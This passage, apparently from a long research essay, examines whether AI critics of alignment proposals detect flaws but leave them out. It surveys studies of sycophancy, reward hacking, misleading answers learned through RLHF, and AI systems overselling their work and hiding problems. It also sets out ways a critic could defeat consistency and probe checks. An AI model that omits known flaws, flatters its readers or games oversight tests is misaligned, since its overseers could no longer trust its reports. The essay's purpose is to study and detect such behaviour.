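Critiques can also catch flaws that verdicts miss. McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to tell whether a contractor had planted a bug in code, adding a large amount of extra training data to make them as accurate as possible. In the 10 per cent of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, their critic models still caught the planted bug about 54 per cent of the time.

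The critics reported flaws here, but they should have had almost none to report if a discriminator's verdicts were a good measure of what a model knows. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a discriminator isn't enough to extract a model's knowledge, and left the gap between critics and discriminators to future work. One likely reason for the gap is that a critic has to go through the code and quote particular lines, while a discriminator only has to output a probability. The critic and discriminator were also trained differently, so one could have learned things that the other hadn't.

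This makes the 2022 result harder to interpret. A gap between a model's verdict and its critique might come from clues that have nothing to do with flaws. Even when there is no gap, the proposal might contain flaws that the model would find if it searched more thoroughly.

In an appendix to the same paper, McAleese and colleagues report that CriticGPT did relatively better on planted bugs than on natural ones. They explain that it "learns to omit many types of error" that were rare among the planted bugs. On natural bugs, the version of CriticGPT without the extra search step could be less thorough than ChatGPT, which the team prompted to write critiques for comparison. Both started from the same partly trained model.

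Training a critic can teach it to leave out whole types of flaw, but nobody checked whether it still detects them. McAleese and colleagues attribute the drop in thoroughness partly to CriticGPT's having had less training than ChatGPT, and partly to its being more cautious, since it also raised fewer false alarms. The errors CriticGPT dropped were also ones that contractors rarely planted, which is different from errors that reviewers would reject. Still, the result weakens the hope that training on planted flaws will make a critic report everything.

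Some of the critics' other failures do seem to come from not detecting the flaws. In one experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, using a critique of each. The critiques made no significant difference, because the critics couldn't spot the bugs.

### Errors that models register and pass over

More recent studies look in a model's internal activity for signs that it has detected a flaw, rather than relying on its verdicts. Most of these studies concern facts or arithmetic.

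When a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and a model agrees, the model may have missed the mistake, or it may have detected the mistake and agreed anyway. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues for the second explanation. He tested twelve open models from five companies on false statements presented on their own and on false beliefs expressed by a user. In each situation, he identified the attention heads (the components that pass information between different parts of a text) that responded most strongly to falsehood. In the median model, 67 per cent of the top heads were the same in both situations.

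Pandey then silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The model's rate of agreement with mistaken users rose from 28 to 81 per cent, but its accuracy at judging plain factual statements barely changed, from 69 to 70 per cent. The heads therefore seem to help the model disagree with mistaken users, and the model can judge facts without them.

When Meta updated the training of one of its 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the new version agreed with mistaken users about a tenth as often, but the shared heads were still there. Training apparently changed how often these models reported an error much more than whether they detected it. A similar split could exist in a critic, which would be good news because better training could then get the critic to report flaws it already detects.

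Pandey's results apply only partly to critiques of alignment proposals. Pandey uses "lying" to mean a measurable signal that separates true statements from false ones, and makes no claim about intent. On contested opinions, many of the same heads were active but produced an unrelated signal. Some flaws in alignment proposals depend on plain facts, such as whether the same people labelled both sets of statements. Many others are closer to matters of opinion, and Pandey's results give less reason to think that models detect those.

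*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that a user's stated opinion suppresses the model's learned knowledge, and that this happens in the later layers of its network, just before the answer. Whether the user claimed expertise made no difference. "I believe" led to more agreement than "they believe", so a researcher who writes "I think this probe works" might get a gentler critique than one who attributes the view to a colleague. This is flattery, which differs from human simulation because a human simulator could omit flaw B even if nobody had expressed a view. But both studies make it more plausible that a model can detect something and leave it out of its answer.

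### A wrong step in the sum

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) ran five versions of small open models on 1,400 worked arithmetic problems with two to four steps. The experiments did not involve flattery. In 900 of the problems, they replaced the answer to one of the earlier steps with a wrong one, and the model had to continue from there. Some wrong answers were off by one, and others came from adding where the problem called for multiplying.

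Given one corrupted problem and one clean one, a probe reading the models' internal activity scored the corrupted one higher more than 98 per cent of the time in every model. Signals from the models' output, such as how certain they were of the next word, did so no more than 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Asking the models how confident they were didn't help either. They gave almost only very high or very low ratings, and were wrong about equally often in both cases. One model could reason at length before answering, and the gap remained when it did.

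This looks very much like a detected flaw that goes unreported, but the probe may have picked up a difference that the model doesn't treat as a mistake. The probe also couldn't predict which of the corrupted problems would end in a wrong final answer, so the information it read may have had little influence on what the model did next. However, Goel and colleagues found that a probe trained on four types of error could detect a fifth, which makes it less likely that the probe had only memorised particular wrong numbers.

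The study also tested telling the model to recheck its work whenever the probe flagged an error. This made correct answers wrong about as often as it fixed wrong ones. If the model had clearly recognised the error and merely failed to mention it, rechecking should have helped more. But these models were not asked to list the errors in the earlier steps. A critic is asked to do this, and might do much better.

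*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) gives a reason to expect a smaller gap. The study compared error predictions based only on a model's output with predictions that also used its internal activity. It used the same kind of score as Goel and colleagues, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On multiple-choice questions, adding internal activity raised the score by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers existed in a database, it raised the score by less than 0.005, although predictions from the output alone were already close to perfect.

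The two results may be compatible, because Goel and colleagues planted errors in text that the model read, while the other study looked at mistakes in the models' own responses. A model that had detected its own mistake might have avoided making it. A critic mostly reads text it did not write, so its situation is closer to the planted errors. The output signals in the second study were also a stronger baseline, so the size of the gap could depend a good deal on how carefully someone reads the output.

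### Problems that go unmentioned in ordinary work

A few other studies and reports describe models passing over problems in more realistic work. They show the omission more clearly than the detection.

*One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) tested whether models report defects in published grading schemes. Some schemes have gaps, meaning cases that no category covers. For instance, a scheme might define one to four faults as "mild" and six or more as "severe", leaving five without a category. The models could answer "none" when no category applied. When told to act as experienced graders, they put most of these cases into a single category without comment. When told to apply the text exactly as written, they still reported gaps much less reliably than they handled ordinary cases.

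An experienced grader might well do the same, choosing the nearest category without reporting the problem. The behavior is therefore a fairly good example of what a human simulator would do with a defective document. However, a model that fills a gap without saying so may never have noticed it. Some of the results were also inconclusive, and a technical fault lost parts of some replies.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes similar behaviour in AI systems working on longer tasks. In his experience, they oversell their work, play down or omit problems, and say they have finished when they clearly haven't. He sees this mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. These are one researcher's observations, and they concern a model's reports on its own work, which it has an obvious incentive to present favourably. A model critiquing somebody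 else's proposal doesn't have that incentive, although it may have a similar one to make its critique look thorough.

More hopefully, a comment under *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that current models don't strategically cover up their mistakes and will generally admit to them when asked directly. If the same is true of models acting as critics, many unreported flaws are omissions that a direct question would reveal. But a reviewer would still have to know what to ask, and someone who hadn't already thought of flaw B might not ask whether the same people labeled both sets of statements.

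Training on human feedback may be one source of these habits. An older paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), found that such training could make models more convincing without making them more correct. This is what we would expect if evaluators reward answers whose flaws they miss. But a model can become more persuasive about a wrong answer without detecting that it is wrong, so the finding is stronger evidence that training rewards misleading answers than that models hide flaws they know about.

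None of these studies tests an alignment critic directly. To do that, researchers would have to give a critic a proposal with a known flaw, establish that the critic had detected it, and then see whether the critique mentioned it. The second step is the hard one, because asking the critic about the flaw may bring it to the critic's attention, and if researchers don't ask, they have to find other evidence that the critic detected it.

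## How could reviewers notice the failure from a critic's behaviour?

A single critique can't show whether the critic missed a flaw or noticed it and left it out, but comparing the critic's work on several related tasks can reveal more. Christiano and colleagues suggested such a comparison for the vault, and Bowkis and colleagues suggested testing AI systems on research whose results people already know. Adapting these and similar ideas to alignment proposals gives five tests that use only what the critic writes. The critic should handle every task in a fresh session so that it can't adjust its answers to match earlier ones.

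### The same flaw, plain and disguised

Christiano and colleagues imagine a person noticing two almost identical cases in the vault, one with obvious tampering and one with hidden tampering. If the reporter mentions tampering only in the obvious case, it may be a human simulator.

To test a critic this way, researchers could write two versions of the honesty-probe proposal. The visible version states in one sentence that the same annotators labelled the training and test statements, and adds that they sometimes make mistakes. The disguised version includes the same facts but describes the training labels in the methods section and the test labels in an appendix. A panel then reads the disguised version to confirm that people miss flaw B (the probe may track the annotators' beliefs). A direct translator that detects the flaw in both versions names it in both, whereas a human simulator names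 it only in the visible one.

This disguise exposes only a critic that reports expected flaws. If reviewers would accept flaw B once someone pointed to the appendix, a critic that reports accepted flaws would name it in both versions and pass. Some pairs therefore need a disguise that also makes reviewers reject the objection, such as a reassuring paragraph about the annotators' qualifications that doesn't address the problem.

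A critic may catch fewer disguised flaws for innocent reasons, mainly that they are harder to detect. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted subtle, clear and blatant errors into recent papers, and almost every AI reviewer they tested caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. An honest critic would probably also catch fewer flaws when they are disguised.

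It is also safer to disguise a flaw by moving or rewording facts than by deleting them, because an honest critic could miss a flaw hidden by deletion. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting text. Every system missed the same seven errors, and all seven were deletions. For one of them, Litvak had removed the details of the study's pre-registration and a statement that the paper reported all its measures.

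AI reviews also vary when a paper changes only in harmless ways. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) made such changes, such as switching between British and American spelling or moving tables to the end, and compared the points in AI reviews of the original and altered versions. Depending on the system, only 27 to 57 per cent of all the points appeared in both reviews. One pair of proposals is therefore very weak evidence, so researchers need many pairs, along with control pairs that differ only in harmless ways.

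### The same proposal, a different reader

Researchers could also keep the proposal the same and change who the critic thinks will read the critique. One prompt might say that the readers are machine-learning engineers, and another that they are measurement specialists. Both would ask for every serious flaw. A direct translator might explain flaw B differently to the two groups, but it would tell both groups about the flaw. A human simulator would mention the flaw to the measurement specialists, who would probably expect it, and leave it out for the engineers.

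Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that are easy for a specialist to judge but hard for anyone else. Such tasks would suit this test because specialists can supply the right answer while the critic writes for non-specialists.

A critic might have good reasons to adapt to its readers, for example by sparing beginners a minor technicality. Asking for a complete list of flaws makes this less likely. The description of the reader may also work as a hint, which is a more awkward problem. For example, a model that reads the word "measurement" might check the labels more carefully and detect a flaw it would otherwise miss.

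Prompts can have very large effects of this kind. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code, an AI coding agent, either a one-sentence request for a referee report or detailed reviewing instructions, with the same model and tools in both cases. With the detailed instructions, it caught 61 per cent of the inserted errors in astrophysics papers, up from 29 per cent, and 73 per cent in machine-learning papers, up from 34 per cent. In astrophysics, the agent wrote and ran 21 substantial Python scripts under the detailed instructions and none under the short request. Under the short request, it had apparently not looked for many of the errors it missed.

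Reviewers could reduce this problem by giving equally strong hints in both prompts. Both prompts could describe the readers as specialists in labelling, with one saying that they worry about reusing annotators and the other saying that they consider the worry overblown. Both prompts would then bring the issue to the critic's attention. If the critic raises flaw B only for the worried readers, it is less likely to have missed the flaw because it didn't look, though the other group's opinion may have honestly persuaded it.

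Some evidence suggests that details outside the research itself can change a model's verdict. The draft project page for *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) describes an earlier study in which models rated economics papers under different authors' names. The models reportedly favoured prominent men over prominent women, and elite institutions over others. The study varied the author rather than the reader, so it is only a loose parallel.

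Passing this test isn't very reassuring, because a critic rated by the same sort of reviewer throughout training may have learned to simulate that reviewer whatever the prompt says.

### The critique beside the critic's other work

Besides asking a critic to criticise the honesty-probe proposal, researchers could ask it, in separate sessions, to score the proposal, forecast the results of follow-up experiments and rewrite the plan. Suppose it forecasts that the probe would do badly on statements marked by new annotators, or adds new annotators to its rewritten plan. A direct translator would explain in its critique why new annotators matter, while a human simulator might mention only flaw A (too few test cases) and objection C (the method will not scale).

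The score is the least useful of these outputs, because developers often train models to match human scores. The planned Alignment journal summarises a preliminary comparison by the Unjournal, which pays experts to review research publicly. On a few dozen papers, the strongest models' ratings correlated with human ratings about as well as human ratings did with each other. A model could achieve this by judging the papers well or by predicting the reviewers' ratings.

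Forecasts are better because developers can check them against results instead of opinions. But the forecast must concern an experiment whose result the flaw would affect. If the follow-up uses the same annotators, even a critic that has detected flaw B should forecast a high score. Researchers should also mix the important question with many others, or the question could alert the critic to the labels.

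Each mismatch may still have an ordinary cause. The critic may give a low score because the writing is poor, or forecast a disappointing result because ambitious experiments often disappoint. It may add new annotators as routine good practice, or notice the problem only while rewriting the plan. Reviewers can check this by repeating everything with a sound version of the proposal, identical except that new annotators mark the test statements. If the forecast improves, the flaw probably affected the original forecast.

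### Projects that have already finished

The tests so far require researchers to write or alter proposals. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed projects whose results appeared after the model's training data ended. These projects involve the kind of difficult judgement that alignment research requires, but people now know some of the answers. Researchers could also test older models, because more projects have finished since those models' training data ended.

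Reviewers could test a critic on the original versions of plans whose flaws have since come to light. A panel that doesn't know the results lists its objections, then sees the known flaws and says which ones it would have accepted as real at the time. The critic reviews the same plans. A human simulator would name only flaws that the panel raised or would have accepted. A direct translator would also name any flaws it detected that the panel would have rejected.

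This test compares critiques with the projects' results, so a flaw that every reviewer missed can still count. But a flaw that a whole panel missed was probably hard to foresee, and the critic may have missed it for the same reason. Asking the critic for a forecast helps. If it predicted that the project would fail but gave no serious reason in its critique, it is more likely to show human-simulator failure than a critic that expected success. Projects can also fail through bad luck, with no flaw in the plan.

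The critic must not have seen the results. Zubeldia and colleagues took each of their two sets of papers from a single day after the training cutoff of every model they used. Reinstein and colleagues planned to begin with 59 papers that already had public evaluations, then move to papers whose evaluations were still unpublished.

Alignment research has a more basic shortage of known answers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that predicting the result of an honesty evaluation is only as useful as the evaluation itself. A finished project might confirm flaw B by showing that a probe fails on independently labelled statements, but it would rarely settle whether we can learn anything about a much stronger model from an experiment on a weak one.

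### Answers that contradict each other

Another approach is to ask a critic several related questions and check whether its answers are consistent. ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), a benchmark that Cooper and colleagues include in their index of conceptual reasoning, does this with questions whose answers are hard to look up. It asks separate instances of a model for probabilities or preferences, then checks whether the responses are consistent. For example, the probability that two claims are both true can't be higher than the probability that the first is true.

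The dataset has nearly 14,000 of these constraints, in 18 types. A model wrote them and an automated process checked them. Cooper and colleagues then checked and approved 567 by hand, and the index uses only those. A perfectly consistent model would score 100, and even the best models still score well below that.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists several rules that researchers could use with critics. If *F* is the probability a model gives to a claim, then:

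- *F*(*P*) + *F*(not *P*) = 1.
- Two wordings of the same claim should get the same probability.
- If *P* implies *Q*, then *F*(*P*) ≤ *F*(*Q*).
- *F*(*P*) + *F*(*Q*) = *F*(*P* or *Q*) + *F*(*P* and *Q*).

For the honesty probe, let *P* be "the probe catches at least nine in ten of the falsehoods that fool the annotators" and *Q* be "the probe catches at least half of them". Suppose researchers ask a critic how likely each claim is, quoting the probe's 95 per cent accuracy when they ask about *P* and describing who marked the test statements when they ask about *Q*. A human simulator might give *P* a probability of 0.70, because a reviewer would be impressed by the accuracy, and *Q* a probability of 0.40, because a reviewer would doubt the labels. These answers contradict each other, because *P* implies *Q* and so cannot be more likely than *Q*. A direct translator with the same facts might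 give 0.10 for *P* and 0.25 for *Q*.

However, contradictions are common and usually need no special explanation. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) found that language models often failed consistency tests, especially on negation and on claims that something is in two places at once. Larger models weren't always more consistent, though the paper warns against concluding that they reason worse overall. A critic's contradictions would be suspicious only if they were more common on questions that reviewers tend to get wrong than on similar questions they get right.

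Consistent answers prove even less. A reviewer who firmly believes that the annotators are reliable could answer every question about the probe consistently and be wrong each time, and so could a critic that simulated this reviewer.

### A worked example with 100 pairs

Combining the paired proposals with the critic's scores makes both tests more informative. In an invented example, researchers write 100 pairs of flawed proposals, with the flaw visible in one version and disguised in the other. They also write a sound version of each disguised proposal. The critic "marks down" a disguised proposal if it scores that proposal lower than the sound version.

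The critic names the visible flaw 92 times and the disguised flaw 40 times, but it marks down 85 of the 100 disguised proposals. It names the flaw in at most 40 of those 85, so it marks down at least 45 without naming the flaw. The number can't be higher than 60, because it fails to name the flaw in only 60 disguised proposals.

Before treating these 45 cases as suspicious, researchers need to know how often the critic lowers its score for no reason. They can measure this by making harmless edits to sound proposals. If the critic marks down 30 per cent of those, it would lower its score in about 18 of the 60 cases even if it reacted to none of the flaws. Suppose it always lowers the score when it reacts to a flaw, and does so 30 per cent of the time otherwise. If it reacted to *d* of the 60 flaws, then *d* + 0.3 × (60 − *d*) = 45, which makes *d* about 39. But if it marked down 75 per cent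 of the harmlessly edited proposals, chance alone could account for all 45 cases (0.75 × 60).

With the lower error rate, the result is good evidence that the critic's scores respond to something correlated with the flaw, so failure to notice anything wrong can't explain all of the drop from 92 to 40. But this doesn't show that the critic is a human simulator. The table shows what five kinds of critic might do, assuming that unaided reviewers would notice 40 of the disguised flaws and mark down only those proposals.

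| Kind of critic | Names visible flaw | Names disguised flaw | Marks down disguised proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects most flaws and reports them | 92 | 80 | 85 |
| Simulates reviewers in critiques but not in scores | 92 | 40 | 85 |
| Senses a problem but can't say what it is | 92 | 40 | 85 |
| Simulates reviewers in both critiques and scores | 92 | 40 | 40 |
| Doesn't detect most disguised flaws | 92 | 40 | 40 |

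The second and third critics get the same results, but the third has a discriminator-critique gap, which more honest reporting wouldn't fix. Researchers could try to tell them apart by showing the critic six passages from the proposal and asking which one lowered its score most. A critic that reliably picks the passage about the annotators has located the problem, so it is less likely that the critic can't express it. But the list of passages may have helped it find the flaw.

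A more serious limitation is that the last two critics also get the same results, though one simulates people thoroughly enough to reproduce their scores and the other is just bad at finding flaws. The combined test can expose a partial human simulator, but a critic with few unexplained low scores could still be a thorough one. Forecasts might distinguish these two critics, if training has kept the forecasts accurate.

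A critic may also leave out the disguised flaw because it found three others it considered worse. Researchers should ask for a full list of flaws and read the other objections in the 45 cases. If those objections are valid and apply equally to the sound version of the proposal, they don't explain the lower score. If they are complaints like objection C and appear only when the flaw is present, the critic may be giving reviewers an acceptable reason for a judgement it reached on other grounds.

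### Evidence from scientific peer review

Dycke and Gurevych ran something close to this combined test on ordinary research papers. They used a language model to break the reasoning in 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing, for instance by changing a correlation into a causal claim or weakening a result without changing the conclusion. This produced 391 flawed versions, and they made 540 harmless variants for comparison. People who checked a sample judged that about 90 per cent of the edits meant to break the reasoning did make the paper less sound.

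The researchers then measured how much each AI review discussed soundness, how positive it was and what score it gave. For every system, the planted flaws had no statistically significant effect on any of these measures. An artificial reviewer that mentioned the planted flaw and lowered its score did produce a significant effect, so the method could detect one.

If the systems had detected the flaws but left them out to suit human readers, their scores might still have fallen. The scores didn't fall, so the simplest explanation is that the systems mostly failed to detect the flaws. However, a critic that also simulated reviewers when scoring would give the same result, and averages could hide a few exceptions. The systems, which included GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, were also fairly weak by current standards.

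Newer systems find many more errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) inserted errors into papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. On a subset of 24 papers, the best system caught 72 per cent of the errors. It caught 85 per cent of errors in experimental design or analysis and 70 per cent of errors in reasoning, but only 47 per cent of small changes to the mathematics.

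Zubeldia and colleagues inserted 357 errors into 30 papers. The best system caught 71 per cent of the astrophysics errors, and a different system caught 81 per cent of the machine learning errors. When three leading models got the same one-sentence prompt, their success rates differed by about 50 percentage points. In Litvak's psychology papers, the best system caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30.

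Different systems also miss different errors. Pooling the findings of Litvak's systems brought the total to 93, and pooling six models in the study by Nguyen and colleagues raised the share from 72 to 83 per cent. If the systems were all closely simulating the same typical reviewer, they should miss more of the same errors. This suggests that many omissions come from the limitations of particular models. Running the same model three times on Litvak's papers didn't find any more errors, so a second model may be a better check on a critic than a second run of the same model.

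However, these benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting human simulation. Most of the planted errors are specific enough for a person to confirm once somebody points them out, so a critic that reported only flaws people would accept could still get a very high score. *FLAWS* comes closer to what matters for alignment proposals, because the error in each of its 713 paper-error pairs undermines one of the paper's main claims. But people can presumably confirm many of those errors too.

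The benchmarks also provide little evidence about invented objections. Litvak didn't measure false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues measured them on papers without inserted errors and found that, for most systems, fewer than 10 per cent of objections were clearly false. But an AI model had first set aside the claims that were open to interpretation, so a complaint as vague as objection C might never have reached the judges.

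Errors found after publication are less artificial than planted ones, since they got past real people. Dycke and Gurevych mention earlier work by Zhang and Abernethy in which GPT-4o-mini found around 40 per cent of the errors in withdrawn papers. They think this figure partly reflects the kind of error, because a model can spot a mistake in a well-known formula from memory with very little reasoning. Recognising Flaw B, by contrast, requires combining two facts about one particular experiment.

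### How much do AI and human reviewers overlap?

If a critic reports expected flaws, its points should closely resemble those that people make. Nguyen and colleagues compared the paragraphs that three AI systems and human reviewers commented on in 70 machine-learning papers. On average, about 7 paragraphs per paper drew comments from both groups, 15 from the AI systems alone, and 9 from the people alone. The overlap was therefore only about 23 per cent of the paragraphs that either group commented on.

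People wrote 39 per cent of the comments overall, but 80 per cent of those about novelty and other issues affecting the whole paper. The AI systems focused more on technical details, experiments and particular claims.

This is evidence against the simplest form of human simulation, in which an AI reviewer only repeats what people would say. It isn't conclusive, because human reviewers also disagree, and the AI could simulate typical reviewers without matching the few who reviewed a given paper. Two reviewers can also comment on the same paragraph but make different points, or make the same point about different paragraphs.

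Low overlap is much weaker evidence about flaws that reviewers accept. The Alignment journal summarises a trial at the AAAI-26 conference in which all 22,977 papers in full review received an AI review. In a survey with 5,834 responses, 46.6 per cent said that the AI had raised concerns people would struggle to catch, and 49.4 per cent that it had missed things people would catch. Only 13.8 per cent said it had changed their evaluation. A critic that reports only what reviewers will accept could produce all of these results.

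People sometimes reject correct objections. Nguyen and colleagues put one review system online and collected votes on its comments. Of 283 comments that users voted down, an AI judge classed 109 as false alarms and 63 as correct points that the author had dismissed. The researchers checked a sample and thought some of these points were minor. Still, rewarding a critic based on such votes would penalise some correct points.

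### When a critic learns to look consistent

Christiano and colleagues considered running the reporter on many inputs during training and penalising it when its answers looked suspicious together, even if each was plausible alone. A simple human simulator gives the most convincing answer in each case separately. To avoid the penalty, it would need to work out what it would say in a huge number of related cases, without knowing which ones the developers would compare, so answering honestly might take less computation.

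Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a reporter that learns to pass the consistency checks people can apply. They suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would establish the truth. Cheating might also stay easy as the predictor grows more complex, because it depends mostly on how people reason. They describe this argument as "very far from watertight", and think that some consistency check may still give honest reporting a large advantage.

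The danger is greatest if developers train a critic on the same tests they use to check it. Keeping those tests out of training removes the direct incentive to cheat on them, although a capable critic might still recognise a test.

The changed-reader test would be the easiest to defeat. The critic could simulate the same panel no matter who the prompt says will read the critique. Its list of flaws would then stay the same, as a direct translator's would.

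A critic could defeat the logical consistency test with a little more work. It would need to form one coherent picture of what a reviewer believes, for example that the annotators are reliable, and answer every question from that picture. Its answers would then repeat people's mistakes without their contradictions.

With paired proposals, a critic could avoid a mismatch by naming the disguised flaw whenever a reviewer could have recognised a plainer version of it. That would improve the critique by bringing in flaw B. The test would fail only for flaws that researchers can't make visible because they don't know about them or lack the concepts to describe them. A critic could also avoid a mismatch by leaving the flaw out of both critiques, but researchers would notice that it had missed something obvious.

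Comparing a critique with the critic's score would stop working once the critic learned to give the score its critique seemed to justify. Forecasts are harder to adjust, because changing them to fit the critique would make them less accurate. But the critic could still forecast accurately and give a reason reviewers would accept instead of the real one. For example, it might correctly predict that the honesty probe will fail a later test but blame the small sample when the real problem is the labels.

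Tests on finished projects are the hardest for a critic to fake, because it can't change what happened. But it could learn to report the flaws that later results tend to expose and still leave out those that no experiment is likely to reveal.

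## Can a look inside the model show what the critic left out?

In the example with 100 pairs of proposals, two critics produced identical results. One detected the disguised flaws but simulated reviewers in both its critiques and its scores, while the other never detected most of the flaws. Their internal activity should differ, because only the first critic represents flaw B (the honesty probe may track the annotators' beliefs). Researchers with access to the critic's weights could look for a representation of flaw B in its internal activity and then check whether the critique mentions the flaw.

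### Training a probe to look for flaw B

As a language model reads, each layer of its network computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Researchers can train a probe on these activations. The invented proposal already contains a probe, the honesty probe, so call this second one the flaw probe. Building it could take four steps:

1. The researchers write 500 pairs of short proposals on varied topics. In one version of each pair, the same annotators mark the training and test cases. In the other, independent people mark the test cases.
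2. The critic reads every proposal. The researchers save its activations from one middle layer at the last token, before the critic writes anything.
3. They fit a weight for each number in the list. If **a** is the list of activations, **w** the list of weights and *b* a constant, the estimated probability of the flaw is σ(**w**·**a** + *b*), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
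4. They test the flaw probe on pairs they held back, with new topics and wording, and choose a threshold for raising an alarm.

The critic then reads the honesty-probe proposal. Suppose the flaw probe gives 0.93, but the critique names only flaw A (too few test cases) and objection C (the method will not scale). Human-simulator failure should produce roughly this combination of probe score and critique.

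How often an alarm is correct depends on how common the flaw is. Suppose the flaw probe catches 90 per cent of flawed proposals and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones. If one proposal in five has the flaw, the probe will raise 220 alarms per 1,000 proposals, and 180 of them will be correct. If only one in fifty has it, the probe will raise 67 alarms, and 18 will be correct.

The flaw probe can also raise an alarm about a real flaw that the critic hasn't recognized. The proposal states who marked the statements, so the critic's activations probably encode that fact even if the critic concluded nothing from it. The probe may have learned to infer the flaw from that fact itself. Harder examples of sound proposals would help. In some of them, the same annotators could mark both sets of statements by copying answers from a reliable record, so that reusing annotators no longer predicts the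 flaw.

### Whose judgement has the probe found?

The flaw probe would have flaw B itself if it were trained on reviewers' verdicts about real proposals, though this would be much quicker than planting flaws. A critic trained on reviewers' judgements presumably represents what reviewers will think, perhaps more clearly than its own doubts. The representation of reviewers' opinions would fit the training labels perfectly, including the mistakes, so a probe would tend to find it. The flaw probe would then miss the flaw in just those cases where the critique also omits it, and the researchers would be reassured by the agreement.

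Researchers can test whether the flaw probe has learned the panel's opinions by running it on proposals the panel misjudged, such as one with a disguised flaw that the panel dismissed and one that the panel wrongly marked down for not scaling. If the probe's alarms match the panel's judgments, it has learned those opinions. The test needs known answers, so it can't cover flaws that nobody understands well enough to plant.

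### Searching without labels

The year after Christiano and colleagues set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed a way to avoid labels altogether. Their paper, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), shares its lead author with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The method, contrast-consistent search, presents each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". A probe assigns each version a probability of being true, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and training minimises

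(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its opposite. A probe could make the first term zero by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises that. The researchers also subtracted the average activation from each group, so that the probe could not just detect which answer the model had been shown. Across six models and ten datasets, the method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. It also stayed accurate when prompts pushed the models towards wrong answers.

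However, the formula does not refer to truth. Suppose the question is whether a proposal has a fatal flaw, and let *h* be 1 if reviewers would say yes and 0 if they would say no. A probe with *p*₁ = *h* and *p*₂ = 1 − *h* has zero loss, and so does a probe that tracks whether the flaw is there. The two probes are therefore indistinguishable by loss, as the two reporters were in the vault example.

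Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that the tie holds for any yes-or-no property of the questions. They also produced it in practice by adding a line to film reviews that gave a fictional character's opinion. The search could then find that opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Collin Burns had suggested that a search would turn up only a few truth-like candidates, including the model's beliefs and what a person would say, and that developers could then work out which was which. That may still be possible, but the film reviews show that the candidates can include the opinion of anyone the text mentions.

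### Models trained to be wrong on cue

To test whether a probe recovers the truth or just the model's answer, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers to questions it can demonstrably answer correctly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). Using 12 datasets, they fine-tuned models to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly otherwise. They trained probes on prompts without Bob and tested them on prompts with Bob.

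They measured how well each method ranks true statements above false ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The best method, an ordinary supervised probe applied to pairs of opposite answers, recovered 89 per cent of the gap in score between the truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if a model's own answers scored 0.95 without Bob and 0.35 with him, the probe would score about 0.88 with him. When the test questions were harder than the training questions, the probe recovered 75 per cent. Probes worked best in the middle layers, which fits the later finding that the layers just before the answer are mainly where a user's opinion overrides what a model has learned.

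This is good evidence that a model can give a wrong answer while the right one remains readable inside it. But the models still needed the right answer for every prompt without Bob, so training favored keeping it. If no reviewer ever accepted flaw B, training never required the critic to state it. The critic might still represent the flaw because it helps with something else, such as forecasting results, but this is less certain than in Mallen and colleagues' models.

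A more recent result shows a simple probe working outside the laboratory. Reward hacking is scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted, for instance by copying a remembered solution. For *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), researchers at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, took simple synthetic code examples and subtracted the average activation without hacking from the average with it. The internet texts that most strongly matched the resulting signal included one about computer makers designing for speed tests and one about a machine-learning system that hid information to cheat. Probes for the signal caught some cases that an AI monitor reading the model's written reasoning had missed, and they worked well beyond their training data.

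A flaw probe trained on 500 invented pairs would need to generalise in the same way. Reward hacking is probably an easier target, because the model itself is doing it and people often write about cheating, whereas Flaw B is a property of somebody else's experiment. Goodfire's signal also might not appear in a human simulator, which can write what reviewers expect without representing this as cheating.

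### Putting questions to the activations

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. An activation oracle is a language model that takes as input another model's activations and a question about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had been given, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations.

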